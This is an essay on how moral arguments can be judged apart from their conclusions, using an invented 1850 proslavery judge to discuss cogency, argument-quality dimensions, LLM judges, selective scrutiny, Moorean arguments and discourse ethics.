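# Judging the quality of moral arguments independently of their conclusions

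## What it means to judge a moral argument apart from its conclusion

Judging a moral argument apart from its conclusion means assessing how good a case it makes, whether or not one agrees with the conclusion. Teachers do this when they mark essays on abortion, as do debate judges and journal referees. Researchers now often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts. The practice rests on the assumption that a judge can hold a moral view and still give a fair mark to an argument against it. This assumption could easily be wrong, because the judge's own view might raise or lower the mark without the judge noticing.

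When people disagree about an issue, such as capital punishment, a researcher can compare the scores that supporters and opponents give the same text. Most of the experiments concern issues like this. It is much harder to check for the influence of a prevailing consensus, a moral view that nearly every available judge at a given time and place holds, because there are few judges who disagree to compare with.

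### A judge in 1850

Take a judge in 1850 who accepts slavery, as nearly everyone he knows does, and who has promised to mark the following argument on its merits. (Judge and argument are both invented. The real disputes over slavery were messier.)

1. Enslaved people can reason, make plans for their own lives and love their children.
2. Slavery gives an owner the power to overrule those plans and sell those children.
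3. Any institution that gives one person this power over someone who can reason, plan and love is wrong.
4. Therefore, slavery is wrong.

He marks from 1 to 5 and tries to be fair.

| Question | His answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Yes. | 5 |
| Do the premises have support? | Line 2 is simply the law. He grants line 1 in part. He sees nothing in favour of line 3. | 2 |
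| Do the premises cohere with his other commitments? | Line 3 clashes with what he believes about property and Scripture. | 1 |
| Is the conclusion true? | No. | Left out, as he promised |

As promised, the judge of 1850 gave full marks for the logic and ignored whether the conclusion was true, but his average score is still below 3. A judge today who followed the same steps would average close to 5, mostly because line 3 seems obvious today and seemed absurd to the judge of 1850.

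A judge can have good support for a premise that doesn't cohere with his other beliefs. He may, for example, have met enslaved people who plainly fit line 1, even though this conflicts with the rest of what he thinks. Coherence can also work in the argument's favour. The judge would presumably be horrified if somebody sold the children of a white farmhand, and line 3 explains why that would be wrong. If he rejects line 3, he needs another explanation that protects the farmhand but not the slave, and line 1 makes such an explanation hard to find. So a judge who checks coherence thoroughly might judge line 3 more favourably than one who stops at the first conflict.

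### Validity, soundness and cogency

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument with the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that anything golden is a time-travel device, and the conclusion that every toaster is a time-travel device. The argument is valid even though every line is false. On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends only on logical form, so the judge of 1850 could replace "slavery" and the other content words with letters and check line 4 without knowing what the argument was about.

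An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. (Some psychologists write "sound" for what logicians call "valid".) A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, so soundness is a poor standard for anyone who wants to judge an argument apart from its conclusion. A judge who is certain that slavery is acceptable, and who grants that line 4 follows, has to think that at least one premise is false. Probability theory can even limit how confident he may be in the premises. But finding a flaw in an argument is no reason to reject its conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

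Validity alone doesn't make a moral argument good. "Slavery is wrong, therefore slavery is wrong" is valid, and also sound if slavery is wrong, but it is a poor argument because its premise only repeats its conclusion.

People who mark everyday arguments therefore tend to look for cogency, the quality of an informal argument whose premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair introduced these three criteria in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. Some thirty years later, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair thought that they still had a place, though in "much-modified roles". *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses the philosopher Trudy Govier's version of the criteria to score how well language models defend their moral verdicts. A premise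 is acceptable if it is reasonable to believe and relevant if it bears on the conclusion, and the premises give adequate grounds if together they are sufficient reason for the conclusion. Irrelevant premises automatically fail as grounds, but premises can also be acceptable and relevant without being sufficient.

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) uses acceptability in place of truth because truth is often unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives a looser standard, that good premises are true "or epistemically acceptable in some way". The change helps the judge of 1850 a little, since he no longer has to settle whether line 3 is true. But he still has to decide whether it is reasonable to believe, and he will rely on his existing beliefs to do so.

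### Why a moral conclusion needs a moral premise

Leaving line 3 out of the antislavery argument would not have avoided the trouble, because lines 1 and 2 only describe what enslaved people are like and what the law lets owners do. It would be callous to accept both lines and deny that slavery is wrong, but it would not be contradictory. A conclusion about what is wrong, or about what somebody ought to do, normally needs at least one premise of the same sort, a point philosophers usually credit to David Hume.

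Attempts to derive an "ought" from purely descriptive premises tend to hide a moral premise. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which presents hand-rated critiques of philosophical arguments, includes this example: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look descriptive. One critique was that the premise about Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and rightly, since a report that somebody holds a moral belief is not itself a moral claim. Another critique was that the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, since anyone who accepts that premise has agreed that we ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks we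 ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the thesis that philosophical arguments are less contentious to evaluate than philosophical conclusions. They admit that this is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that few of the big debates have ever ended, while both sides often agree on which arguments matter. The Dahlia ratings fit the thesis well, but the raters only had to locate a hidden moral premise, which doesn't require holding any particular moral theory. Judges often have to decide whether a moral premise is any good, which makes the thesis harder to defend. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of the argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life and execution violates that right. They find its logic correct and its language clear, but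 add that some people might not accept the premise about the right to life.

Informal logicians think of the premises as the evidence for a conclusion. In a moral argument, part of that evidence is itself a contested moral claim. A reader can check line 2 against the statute book, but no archival research or experiment can settle the moral claim. Freeman, in the journal *Informal Logic*, asked what follows if evaluative premises can be acceptable in the sense of justified, and in particular whether value must then be an objective feature of the world. Judges have to mark essays before anyone has answered that question.

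### The fifteen dimensions of argument quality

Researchers who want to score arguments numerically need criteria more detailed than "cogent". According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), they most commonly adopt the taxonomy that Wachsmuth and colleagues compiled from older literature on argumentation. Its three branches are logic, which concerns whether the premises justify the conclusion; rhetoric, whether the argument persuades; and dialectic, whether it helps people resolve a disagreement. The branches, their subdivisions and an overall score make fifteen dimensions, all defined for an author addressing a target audience.

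| Branch | Dimension | What earns a high score | Target audience in the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | No |
| | Local acceptability | Premises rationally worthy of belief | No |
| | Local relevance | Premises that count for or against the conclusion | No |
| | Local sufficiency | Premises that together make it rational to draw the conclusion | No |
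| Rhetoric | Effectiveness | Persuading the audience, or strengthening its agreement | Yes |
| | Credibility | Making the author worthy of credence | No |
| | Emotional appeal | Emotions that make the audience more open to the arguments | Yes |
| | Clarity | Correct, unambiguous language that keeps to the issue | No |
| | Appropriateness | Language in proportion to the issue that supports credibility and emotion | No |
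| | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order | No |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness | Helping to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Yes |
| | Global acceptability | An audience that accepts the arguments and the way the author states them | Yes |
| | Global relevance | Helping people to arrive at an ultimate conclusion | No |
| | Global sufficiency | Rebutting the counterarguments one can anticipate | No |
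| All | Overall quality | A good argument on the whole | No |

Effectiveness, emotional appeal, reasonableness and global acceptability are defined in terms of the audience, so scores on them depend partly on its prevailing views. If the antislavery argument appears in a Charleston newspaper, its effectiveness is low because the readers would not be persuaded. The same argument scores well when read out at an abolitionist meeting. A judge who gives it these different scores is applying the definition correctly, since effectiveness is partly a fact about the audience. In a later survey, *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) cite two studies in which characteristics of the audience often mattered more for persuasion than the language of the argument did.

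Local acceptability is a borderline case. The taxonomy's definition does not mention an audience, but earlier in the same paper Wachsmuth and colleagues describe an acceptable premise as one that the target audience could rationally believe. They also considered the distinction some theorists draw between persuading a particular audience and convincing a "universal audience" of all reasonable beings. The idea of a universal audience might have helped the abolitionist, but they left it out of the taxonomy, partly because other scholars had doubted that anyone could persuade such an audience or needed to.

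One could ignore the four audience dimensions and read only the logic scores, but people often want the overall score, which is not independent of the audience. Three experts rated 304 arguments from debate websites for Wachsmuth and colleagues. Of all the dimensions, reasonableness had the highest correlation with overall quality (0.86), compared with 0.84 for cogency and 0.81 for effectiveness. The same experts gave all the ratings, so these correlations may partly reflect a general impression of each argument that affected all its scores.

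Newer work with language models still treats the audience's acceptance as part of an argument's quality. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) explains dialectical acceptability as the audience's acceptance of the argument. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind had an LLM judge compare moral arguments on all the dimensions, using a prompt that includes the question "Would the audience accept the arguments and framing?" In it, they warn the judge not to be swayed by length or writing style, but give no such warning about the side an argument takes.

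### Three routes by which a consensus enters the score

Even if a researcher drops every dimension that mentions an audience, a consensus can still affect the score through the judge's view of the premises, through unequal scrutiny, and through the reference labels or rubric that people use to check the judge.

Line 3 failed because of the judge's view of the premises. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, quote the guideline on local acceptability for expert annotators, who supply the ratings. They should accept a premise "if you rationally think it is true", or if they see no reason not to believe that it may be true. The second condition is generous, but a judge in 1850 would have seen plenty of reasons for disbelief. Henselmans and colleagues describe their cogency scores as "independent of normative targets",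 because a utilitarian and a duty-based defence can both do well. That seems right for the 200 dilemmas they used, which came from a set with no clearly preferred answer. It would be less right for line 3 in 1850, when nearly every available judge would have given the same answer to "is it reasonable to believe this?"

Unequal scrutiny, or selective scrutiny, means searching harder for flaws in arguments whose conclusions one rejects. Suppose the judge of 1850 hears a second argument: any institution that guarantees labourers food and shelter for life is right; slavery guarantees labourers food and shelter for life; therefore slavery is right. This argument is valid too. He might well accept it and miss a counterexample to the first premise, which is that a life sentence with hard labour offers the same guarantee. He would have spotted this at once if the conclusion had annoyed him. Researchers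 test for unequal scrutiny with a matched pair, two arguments alike in structure and strength that support opposite conclusions.

Psychologists have named several biases that may affect such a judge. Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid or invalid according to whether its conclusion is believable. Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate or produce arguments in favour of one's own prior opinion. Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, rather than by what one already believes. These would be hard to tell apart in a slaveholder in 1850, because he believes slavery is acceptable, would argue that it is, and profits from its acceptance.

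Language models can make a similar mistake even with no property at stake. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of LLM judges, meaning that a judge may ignore logical errors in the steps and look only at whether the final result is correct. Its example is arithmetic, which has a correct result to check against. When judging a moral argument, the model might treat the prevailing view as the correct result.

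Researchers test a judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings, called reference labels. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared their larger judge with three human experts and found rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.47, about as high as those among the experts (0.43 to 0.55). This is decent evidence that the model rates arguments as those experts do. But if the experts all had the same blind spot, a model that shared it would look more accurate. Agreement between judges has the same weakness. A panel of slaveholders might have agreed about line 3 as often as the two LLM judges of Henselmans and colleagues agreed on whether a defence had failed, which was in 89.6% of cases.

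Datasets of argument quality often don't record what their annotators believed. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 such datasets and found that five recorded the annotators' stance and three recorded their political views. In three of the 103 datasets, the researchers had excluded annotators whose labels were inconsistent with other annotators' labels. This may remove careless annotators, but it would also remove a lone abolitionist from a group that accepted slavery.

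A rubric can also contain a moral view. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, has experts write criteria for each case, which may include that a response "does not highlight morally irrelevant factors". Somebody has to decide which factors are irrelevant. An expert in 1850 might have included an enslaved mother's love for her children, reasoning that the case concerned property, and the argument would then have lost marks for line 1. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) told its LLM judge not to reward or penalise a response for its stance. That instruction is sensible, but it would not have helped here, because a judge applying the 1850 expert's rubric could deduct the marks without considering the stance.

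## Philosophical arguments over whether an unacceptable conclusion counts against an argument

The judge of 1850 gave line 3 of the antislavery argument a low mark because he saw nothing in its favour. On the view Charles Stevenson defends in *Ethics and Language*, he cannot have been wrong about that. Stevenson held that moral judgements express attitudes, and that a reason for a moral judgement is a belief that happens to cause the attitude. Suppose two people learn that foxes feel pain, and only one of them comes to disapprove of hunting. Neither has reasoned badly, on this view, because no rules validate the step from the belief to the attitude. A theorist who listed the "valid" steps would only be listing the ones he was disposed to take. A judge could still check a moral argument for contradictions and factual errors, but beyond that his mark would only reflect how the argument had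 affected him.

R. M. Hare avoided part of this problem by treating a moral argument as an ordinary valid argument with a moral principle, like line 3, among its premises. But on his account, everyone eventually reaches a principle that they simply assert and that someone else may deny.

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, thought that both men had made moral argument too easy to escape. If a man heard all the evidence that the earth is round and then asked why he should believe it, we wouldn't say he had held his ground. We would want to know how he answered the evidence. Foot used the word "rude" to show that evaluative words can also have strict rules of evidence. It expresses disapproval, but it applies only to behaviour that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Someone who grants that a guest caused this kind of offence can't deny that the guest was rude. Someone who calls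 it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, while agreeing that nobody is offended, has abandoned the concept of rudeness rather than taken an unusual view of manners. He may refuse to discuss manners, but if he does discuss them, he can't choose what counts as evidence or reject a conclusion because the evidence doesn't move him.

If that is right, "rude" is a counterexample to the rule that evaluative conclusions need evaluative premises. Foot claimed only that nobody had proved a similar deduction impossible in morals, not that she had found one. She also argued that moral words are tied to harm, benefit and importance, so a rule against running round trees left-handed would not be a moral rule if the people who insisted on it admitted that it was completely pointless.

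Foot argued that we can get such rules of evidence wrong and then correct them, in reply to the suspicion that they just build our own moral code into the definitions of moral words. For example, any criteria that exclude Nietzsche as a moralist are mistaken, because he defended his wish to increase suffering by connecting suffering with strength and individuality.

This helps the antislavery argument up to a point. The judge of 1850 can't say that selling a woman's children does her no harm, or that the harm has no bearing on whether slavery is wrong. But he can grant the harm and say that the benefits outweigh it, or that harm to a slave matters less. Foot held that a man who counts only harm to himself is no longer discussing morality, but she did not consider one who gives more weight to harm to his own race. Her rules may therefore establish that line 1 is relevant, but not how much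 it supports line 3.

### How a rejected conclusion limits belief in the premises

A judge is coherent if his degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Even if there are moral reasons that a fair judge has to weigh, a coherent judge's view of the conclusion still limits how strongly he can believe the premises.

1. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false.
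2. So the probability that at least one premise is false can't be lower than the probability that the conclusion is false.
3. The probability that at least one premise is false can't be higher than the sum of the probabilities that each one is false.

Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty. The uncertainties of the premises must then add up to at least the uncertainty of the conclusion. With three premises of probability *a*, *b* and *c*, and a conclusion of probability *k*:

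(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*) ≥ 1 − *k*

Suppose a judge gives "slavery is wrong" a probability of 0.02. If a valid argument for it has three premises, their uncertainties must add up to at least 0.98. He can't give each premise a probability of 0.9, because their uncertainties would add up to only 0.3. At least one premise must have a probability of about 0.67 or below, and all three must if he spreads the doubt evenly. This is the most lenient case, in which the premises are almost never false together. If he thought the premises equally likely and independent, each could have a probability of at most about 0.27.

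In practice he will doubt some lines more than others. Line 2 is the law, so he gives it a probability of 0.99. If he gives line 1 a probability of 0.8, he can give line 3 at most 0.23. Suppose an abolitionist then introduces him to several formerly enslaved people, and he raises line 1 to 0.95. If he doesn't change his mind about slavery, he can now give line 3 at most 0.08. Better evidence for line 1 has made him doubt line 3 more, and he has made no mistake in probability.

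He could also have adjusted in the other direction. If he kept line 1 at 0.95 and put line 3 at 0.5, he would have to raise his probability that slavery is wrong to at least 0.44. The inequality rules out some combinations of beliefs but doesn't help him choose among the rest. Whether he should give up the premise or the conclusion depends on which has better support, and philosophers disagree about how to tell.

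Rejecting a valid argument's conclusion limits how confident a judge can be in each premise, but this limit weakens as the argument gets longer. With ten premises, he could consistently assign each a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion a probability of 0.02. He would think each premise probably true but be almost certain that at least one was false. So if a rubric has him mark each premise separately, he could give high marks to a long argument that he firmly rejects and low marks to a three-line version of the same case.

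Most everyday arguments are meant to be cogent rather than valid, so a judge who doubts the conclusion can doubt either the premises or how well they support it. Suppose he gives the conclusion a probability of 0.02. If he thinks true premises would make it 80% likely, he can give the premises a joint probability of at most 0.025. Or he can decide that they would make it much less likely than that, and mark the argument down for insufficient support. He can't do this with a valid argument, because he can score validity without regard to the conclusion. But if he is coherent, his confidence in the premises still depends partly on what he thinks of the conclusion, even if he doesn't score the conclusion itself.

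Perhaps someone judging an argument about slavery could grade its premises as a person with no view on slavery would. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, mentions Peter van Inwagen as one philosopher who has tried to define a good argument partly by its effect on an ideal audience of agnostics. When people are divided on an issue, a researcher might find some real agnostics and ask them. When there is a consensus, there are hardly any agnostics, and the judge has to imagine what they would say.

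### Searching harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments

Kelly asked whether people who disagree about capital punishment must be unreasonable if their views move further apart after they read the same mixed evidence. Both sides might be what he calls Kripkean dogmatists, after a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A Kripkean dogmatist who believes that capital punishment deters murder infers that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, so he ignores it to avoid being misled.

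The dogmatist's inference can fail once he has the contrary evidence. He may then no longer be justified in his original belief, and if so, he has no grounds for calling the evidence misleading, even if he was justified beforehand in thinking that it would mislead him. Kelly adds an objection about timing. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, a dogmatist who has no opinion yet will believe whichever he consults first, perhaps because its office is nearer his home, and dismiss the other. It is hard to believe that the order in which he consulted them could determine what he ought to think.

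In the experiments, though, people usually paid more attention to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence. Kelly explains why this matters with two versions of Cebes, who talks with Socrates in Plato's *Phaedo*. Both are sure that humans have no immortal soul, and both hear Socrates argue that humans do have one. The first reasons that the argument must have a flaw because its conclusion is false, and he looks no further. The second also suspects a flaw, but he looks for it and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would have missed this if he had liked the conclusion. His objection is still just as good as if a believer in immortal souls had made it, because Socrates did equivocate.

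People also search selectively for alternative explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A supporter of capital punishment accepts deterrence as the explanation, while an opponent looks for another and may find a good one. An opponent who finds one should give the figures less weight than the supporter does. This might seem to make the order of the evidence matter again, since people who saw the favourable figures first will have searched differently. Kelly answers that the two people no longer have the same evidence in the relevant sense, because one knows of an explanation that the other has never considered.

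He also defends examining evidence unequally. Scientists have limited time, and they spend far more of it on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results the theory already explains. But he doesn't accept the stronger view, suggested by the psychologists who ran the original capital punishment experiment, that people with well-supported opinions can justifiably give contrary studies less weight. That view is a mild form of dogmatism and has the same problem with the order of evidence.

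This defends the second Cebes well as a believer, but less well as a marker of essays. Suppose he reads ten arguments for immortal souls and ten against, each containing an equivocation. He reads the first ten closely and catches eight of the equivocations, then reads the other ten casually and catches three. All eleven of his criticisms are correct, but he is left with two apparently good arguments for souls and seven against. His low marks are fair, but he has marked those nine arguments too highly and should reread them.

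Kelly agrees that people who know about this tendency should allow for it. He imagines a friend who reports every bad thing about a man called Leopold and withholds the good. One can reasonably think badly of Leopold until one learns what the friend has been doing, but should then reconsider. In the same way, people who know that they scrutinise selectively should be less confident of beliefs that have probably benefited from it, especially those they acquired early and have defended ever since. He gives no formula for how much less. On a contested issue, a judge could get some idea by collecting the flaws that each side has found in the other's arguments. This would not have worked well for slavery in a community that accepted it, because few people there were looking for flaws in the proslavery arguments.

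Kelly excuses the person who has never heard of selective scrutiny, since that person believes what the available evidence supports. This verdict relies on evidentialism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the evidence the person has at the time. McWilliams (2021), in *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*, doubts that evidentialism is a complete account of justification, because it implies that self-serving habits of gathering evidence do not make the resulting beliefs unjustified, although intuitively they do. The objection seems fair in the case of the judge of 1850, who may believe what his evidence supports only because it never suited him to examine the proslavery arguments more closely.

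Myers, in *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny*, objects to a different part of the defence. Myers holds that scrutiny is virtuous only if the argument has a real chance of lowering the reader's confidence. Somebody whose mind is already made up evaluates the argument only for show, and has the same faults as the dogmatist. He could predict which arguments he will reject from their conclusions alone. This seems right about the reader, but a flaw that a closed-minded reader finds is still a flaw, and other people can check it. The objection matters most when he searches hard, finds no flaw, and marks the argument down anyway.

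### What it means to search and find nothing

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that finding no flaw is harder to interpret than finding one, and that this difference can push reasonable people's opinions further apart. His model uses a word puzzle in which Haley has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits a string of letters and blanks. A coin toss determined whether there is one, so she starts out 50% confident that a word fits. If one does, she has an even chance of finding it.

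| What happens | Chance | How confident she should then be that a word fits |
|---|---|---|
| A word fits and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 |
| A word fits and she misses it | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| No word fits | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The middle row is the unusual one. Dorst thinks that a string with a hidden word often looks a little word-like, and that Haley should respond to this even though she can't be sure she has seen it. So when she finds nothing, she doesn't know whether her confidence should be 1/3 or 2/3. The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is about 0.58. So before she has seen any letters, she can expect looking to make her more confident on average, even though each look can also be expected to make her more accurate. On the standard Bayesian treatment, her confidence should be 1/3 whenever she finds nothing, and the average stays at exactly 0.5.

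Looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word in a string of letters. A reader who finds one knows what to think, but a reader who finds none may wonder whether he missed it. If he mostly searches the arguments he dislikes, he will drift towards the view he started with. Dorst proves that a long series of such searches can move someone's opinion far in a predictable direction. MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* (2023) reports that ambiguous strings of letters sharply polarized participants in his online experiment with 250 people.

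A critic on the forum LessWrong replies in *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* that Haley could assign a probability to each combination of a word fitting or not and her finding it or not. She would then know exactly how much finding nothing should change her confidence that a word fits, and the predictable shift would disappear. Dorst and the critic disagree about whether she can always do this. A judge of arguments rarely knows how often he overlooks flaws, which favours Dorst. But the reply also suggests a remedy, since a judge who tested himself on arguments with planted flaws would learn roughly how strongly failing to find a flaw indicates that there is none.

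Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks that failing to find a flaw in an argument is often very weak evidence that it is sound. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for somebody who has spent time with it, finds every step compelling and can't say what is wrong. For many people, trick proofs that 1 = 0 and Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are apparently flawless, yet these people still know that 1 is not 0 and that things move. Fantl extends the point to controversial subjects. Clever people have an interest in defending every side of a controversy, often with methods that a layperson can't assess, so a layperson should not be very surprised to meet an apparently flawless argument against something he knows. Somebody who knows that the Holocaust happened needn't stop believing it because he can't answer a denier's argument.

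He concludes that people who know an argument is misleading often shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, meaning with a willingness to lose confidence if they can't find the flaw. He accepts that surprising evidence can destroy knowledge, so his view is not a return to Kripkean dogmatism. Someone whose belief barely qualifies as knowledge may lose that knowledge on meeting any apparently flawless argument against it. Expertise also removes some of the protection against such arguments, since an expert has less reason to expect to be fooled.

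The judge of 1850 can't use this defence, because nobody can know that slavery is acceptable if it isn't. But he thinks he does know it. He would do better to notice that the antislavery argument has three short premises and uses no difficult methods. If he finds line 3 compelling, he can hardly blame a lack of training for not seeing what is wrong with it.

### Rejecting an argument without saying which premise is false

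A person who keeps a belief despite an apparently flawless argument against it is rejecting at least one premise without knowing which. Philosophers call this a Moorean argument, after G. E. Moore, who was surer that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any assumption in a sceptical argument to the contrary. McPherson (2014), in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, explains why this can be sensible with the example of four friends who separately work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. Three get $18.62 and the fourth gets $16.27. It is reasonable to believe the three without finding the fourth's mistake.

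The evidence for the common-sense belief has to be much stronger than the evidence for the premises. If it is only slightly stronger, one should suspend judgement. To compare the two without going through all the evidence again, McPherson uses five indicators:

1. how confident people are of each claim;
2. how many people without philosophical training accept each claim;
3. how many beliefs, and how many kinds of belief, one would have to change;
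4. how well each claim fits with trusted ways of finding things out, such as the senses and science;
5. how easily one could debunk each claim, by explaining why people believe it in a way that removes the reason to trust it.

He applies them to arguments that eating meat is wrong. James Rachels, for example, argued that it is wrong to cause suffering and death to sentient beings without a strong reason, that farming animals for meat does so, and that buying the meat is wrong. A Moorean would answer that drinking a glass of milk is obviously not wrong, so something in such arguments must be mistaken. The first two cases in the table are McPherson's, and the last column covers the same questions for the judge of 1850.

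| Indicator | "I have hands", against a sceptic | "Drinking milk is not wrong", against a vegetarian | "Slavery is not wrong", against an abolitionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Enormous | High, but lower than for hands | High |
| Acceptance | Nearly universal | Wide, with a small but significant group of vegetarians | Nearly everyone the judge knows, but not abolitionists |
| Change required | Almost every belief about the world | Some ethical beliefs | His beliefs about slavery, property and perhaps Scripture |
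| Trusted methods | The sceptic would have to give up most of them | No serious threat | No threat to the senses or science |
| Debunking | Hard | Easy, because eating animals is part of daily life | Easy, because slavery is part of daily life |

The first four indicators strongly support the case for hands, and debunking poses no special threat to it. The first two modestly support the case for milk and the others do not support it, so McPherson concludes that it fails as a Moorean defence. He allows that someone might still think it strong enough to justify suspending judgement about meat, but he is inclined to say that people should then avoid eating meat as a precaution.

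His debunking explanation is that people adjust their values to avoid thinking badly of themselves and those they love. His example is a member of a slave-owning family in the American South before the Civil War. The judge of 1850 fits this explanation well, and across the table as a whole his case looks much like the case for milk. The judge should not have dismissed the antislavery argument merely because he was sure of his own conclusion.

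### Whether the indicators would have worked in 1850

The last column is easy to fill in today, but the judge might have filled it in differently in 1850. He could have counted Scripture among his trusted methods, and the antislavery argument would then have done badly on the fourth indicator because of how he read the Bible. Its result on the second indicator would have depended on whose opinions he counted. McPherson, in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (2009), values agreement because it is conceited to assume that other people reason much worse than oneself. By that standard the judge should have asked enslaved people what they thought of slavery, but a judge who doubted line 1 probably would not have asked them.

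As a historical test, McPherson imagines someone carefully explaining our best arguments against racial and gender inequality to people who took that inequality for granted. He strongly suspects that those people could not reasonably have kept their views. But "our best arguments" are the ones we now think are good. People at the time would also have heard bad arguments for changing their morals, and they needed a way to tell the good arguments from the bad.

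The indicators avoid one kind of hindsight, because they compare a belief with the arguments available at the time. In McPherson's example, somebody raps on a brick and declares that physicists must be wrong to say it is mostly empty space. This fails as an answer to modern physics, but in the seventeenth century, when there was no such theory to answer, it may have been reasonable to treat the solidity of a slab of granite as beyond dispute. On this approach, we can criticise the judge of 1850 for how he treated the arguments he had heard, but not for failing to think of later ones.

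A fairer test is to apply the indicators to moral beliefs that we think the judge got right. He believed that torturing children for fun is wrong. Giving up this belief would also have left his senses, his science and most of his other beliefs unaffected. McPherson finds that even this belief is a weaker Moorean premise than "I have hands" against an error theorist, who holds that nothing is right or wrong. So the third and fourth indicators do little to separate good moral beliefs from bad ones. The first two favour whatever the consensus is, which leaves debunking as the main way to tell good moral beliefs from bad.

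Debunking does distinguish the judge's belief about slavery from his belief about torture. He and his neighbours lived off slavery, and they had no comparable stake in believing that torture is wrong. He could have noticed this in 1850 without knowing how later generations would judge him. But a reformer might have told him that parents do wrong to raise their own children, because a public nursery would treat all children equally. The judge would have been confident that the reformer was mistaken, and nearly everyone would have agreed. Raising children was also a large part of daily life, and parents would have hated to think they were doing wrong. So his belief that parents may raise their own children was as open to debunking as his belief in slavery.

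McPherson answers that a belief is less vulnerable when we have satisfying arguments for it. The judge could have pointed out that children need particular people who love them. But he would have said that he had satisfying arguments for slavery too, and to find out whether they were any good, he would have had to examine their premises, including those he had never thought to question.

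## Discourse ethics and other rules that mention only how people argue

Other people could have questioned the judge's premises. An enslaved woman, for example, could have told him what was wrong with the arguments for slavery that satisfied him. Some philosophers have therefore written standards for who may speak in a moral argument and how they should argue, without specifying which conclusions they may reach. Competitive debating has similar rules, but the philosophers wanted theirs to help settle which moral rules people should live by.

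### Habermas's two principles

Discourse ethics is the theory that moral norms are justified by agreement reached under fair rules of argument. The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, who did the most to develop it, took from Immanuel Kant the idea that a moral rule must be one that everybody could will. Kant thought that each person could run this test alone. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that people who live very differently have to ask one another how a rule looks to them, because they can't rely on imagination to know.

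He states two principles:

- **(D)**, the discourse principle: a norm can be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, meaning a reasoned discussion about what to do.
- **(U)**, the principle of universalization: a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, what its general observance would foreseeably do to each person's interests and values.

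(A "valid" norm here is one that deserves acceptance. The word has nothing to do with whether a conclusion follows from its premises.)

Habermas argues for (U) from what people take for granted whenever they argue seriously. He lists four presuppositions:

1. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded.
2. Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
3. Everyone means what they say.
4. Nobody is under pressure, so only the better reasons move people to say yes or no.

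He reasons that if everyone concerned takes part on equal terms, people will reject any argument that gives their interests less weight. If nobody lies or threatens, only reasons can lead people to accept a norm. So a norm that survives such a discussion is one that all of them could accept together, as (U) requires. The derivation also needs (D) and an account of a moral norm as a rule that binds everybody.

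No real discussion fully meets the four conditions, and nobody could prove that one had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that people may still treat a result as reasonable if they have looked for obvious exclusions, suppressed arguments, manipulation and self-deception, and found none.

### Alexy's rules of discourse

The legal philosopher Robert Alexy wrote out the rules of such a discussion in more detail. *Problems of Discourse Theory* (Alexy, 1988) summarises them, and they fall roughly into three groups. The violations in the last column are invented examples.

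| Group | What the rules ask for | How a slaveholder might break them |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | No contradictions; clear language | He calls a man property when he sells him and a responsible person when he accuses him of theft |
| Procedural | Sincerity; true factual claims; attention to consequences; weighing of reasons; a look at where one's moral convictions came from | He never asks whether he believes in slavery because he lives off it |
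| Participatory | A right for everybody to take part, and equal consideration for everybody | He bars enslaved people from the meeting |

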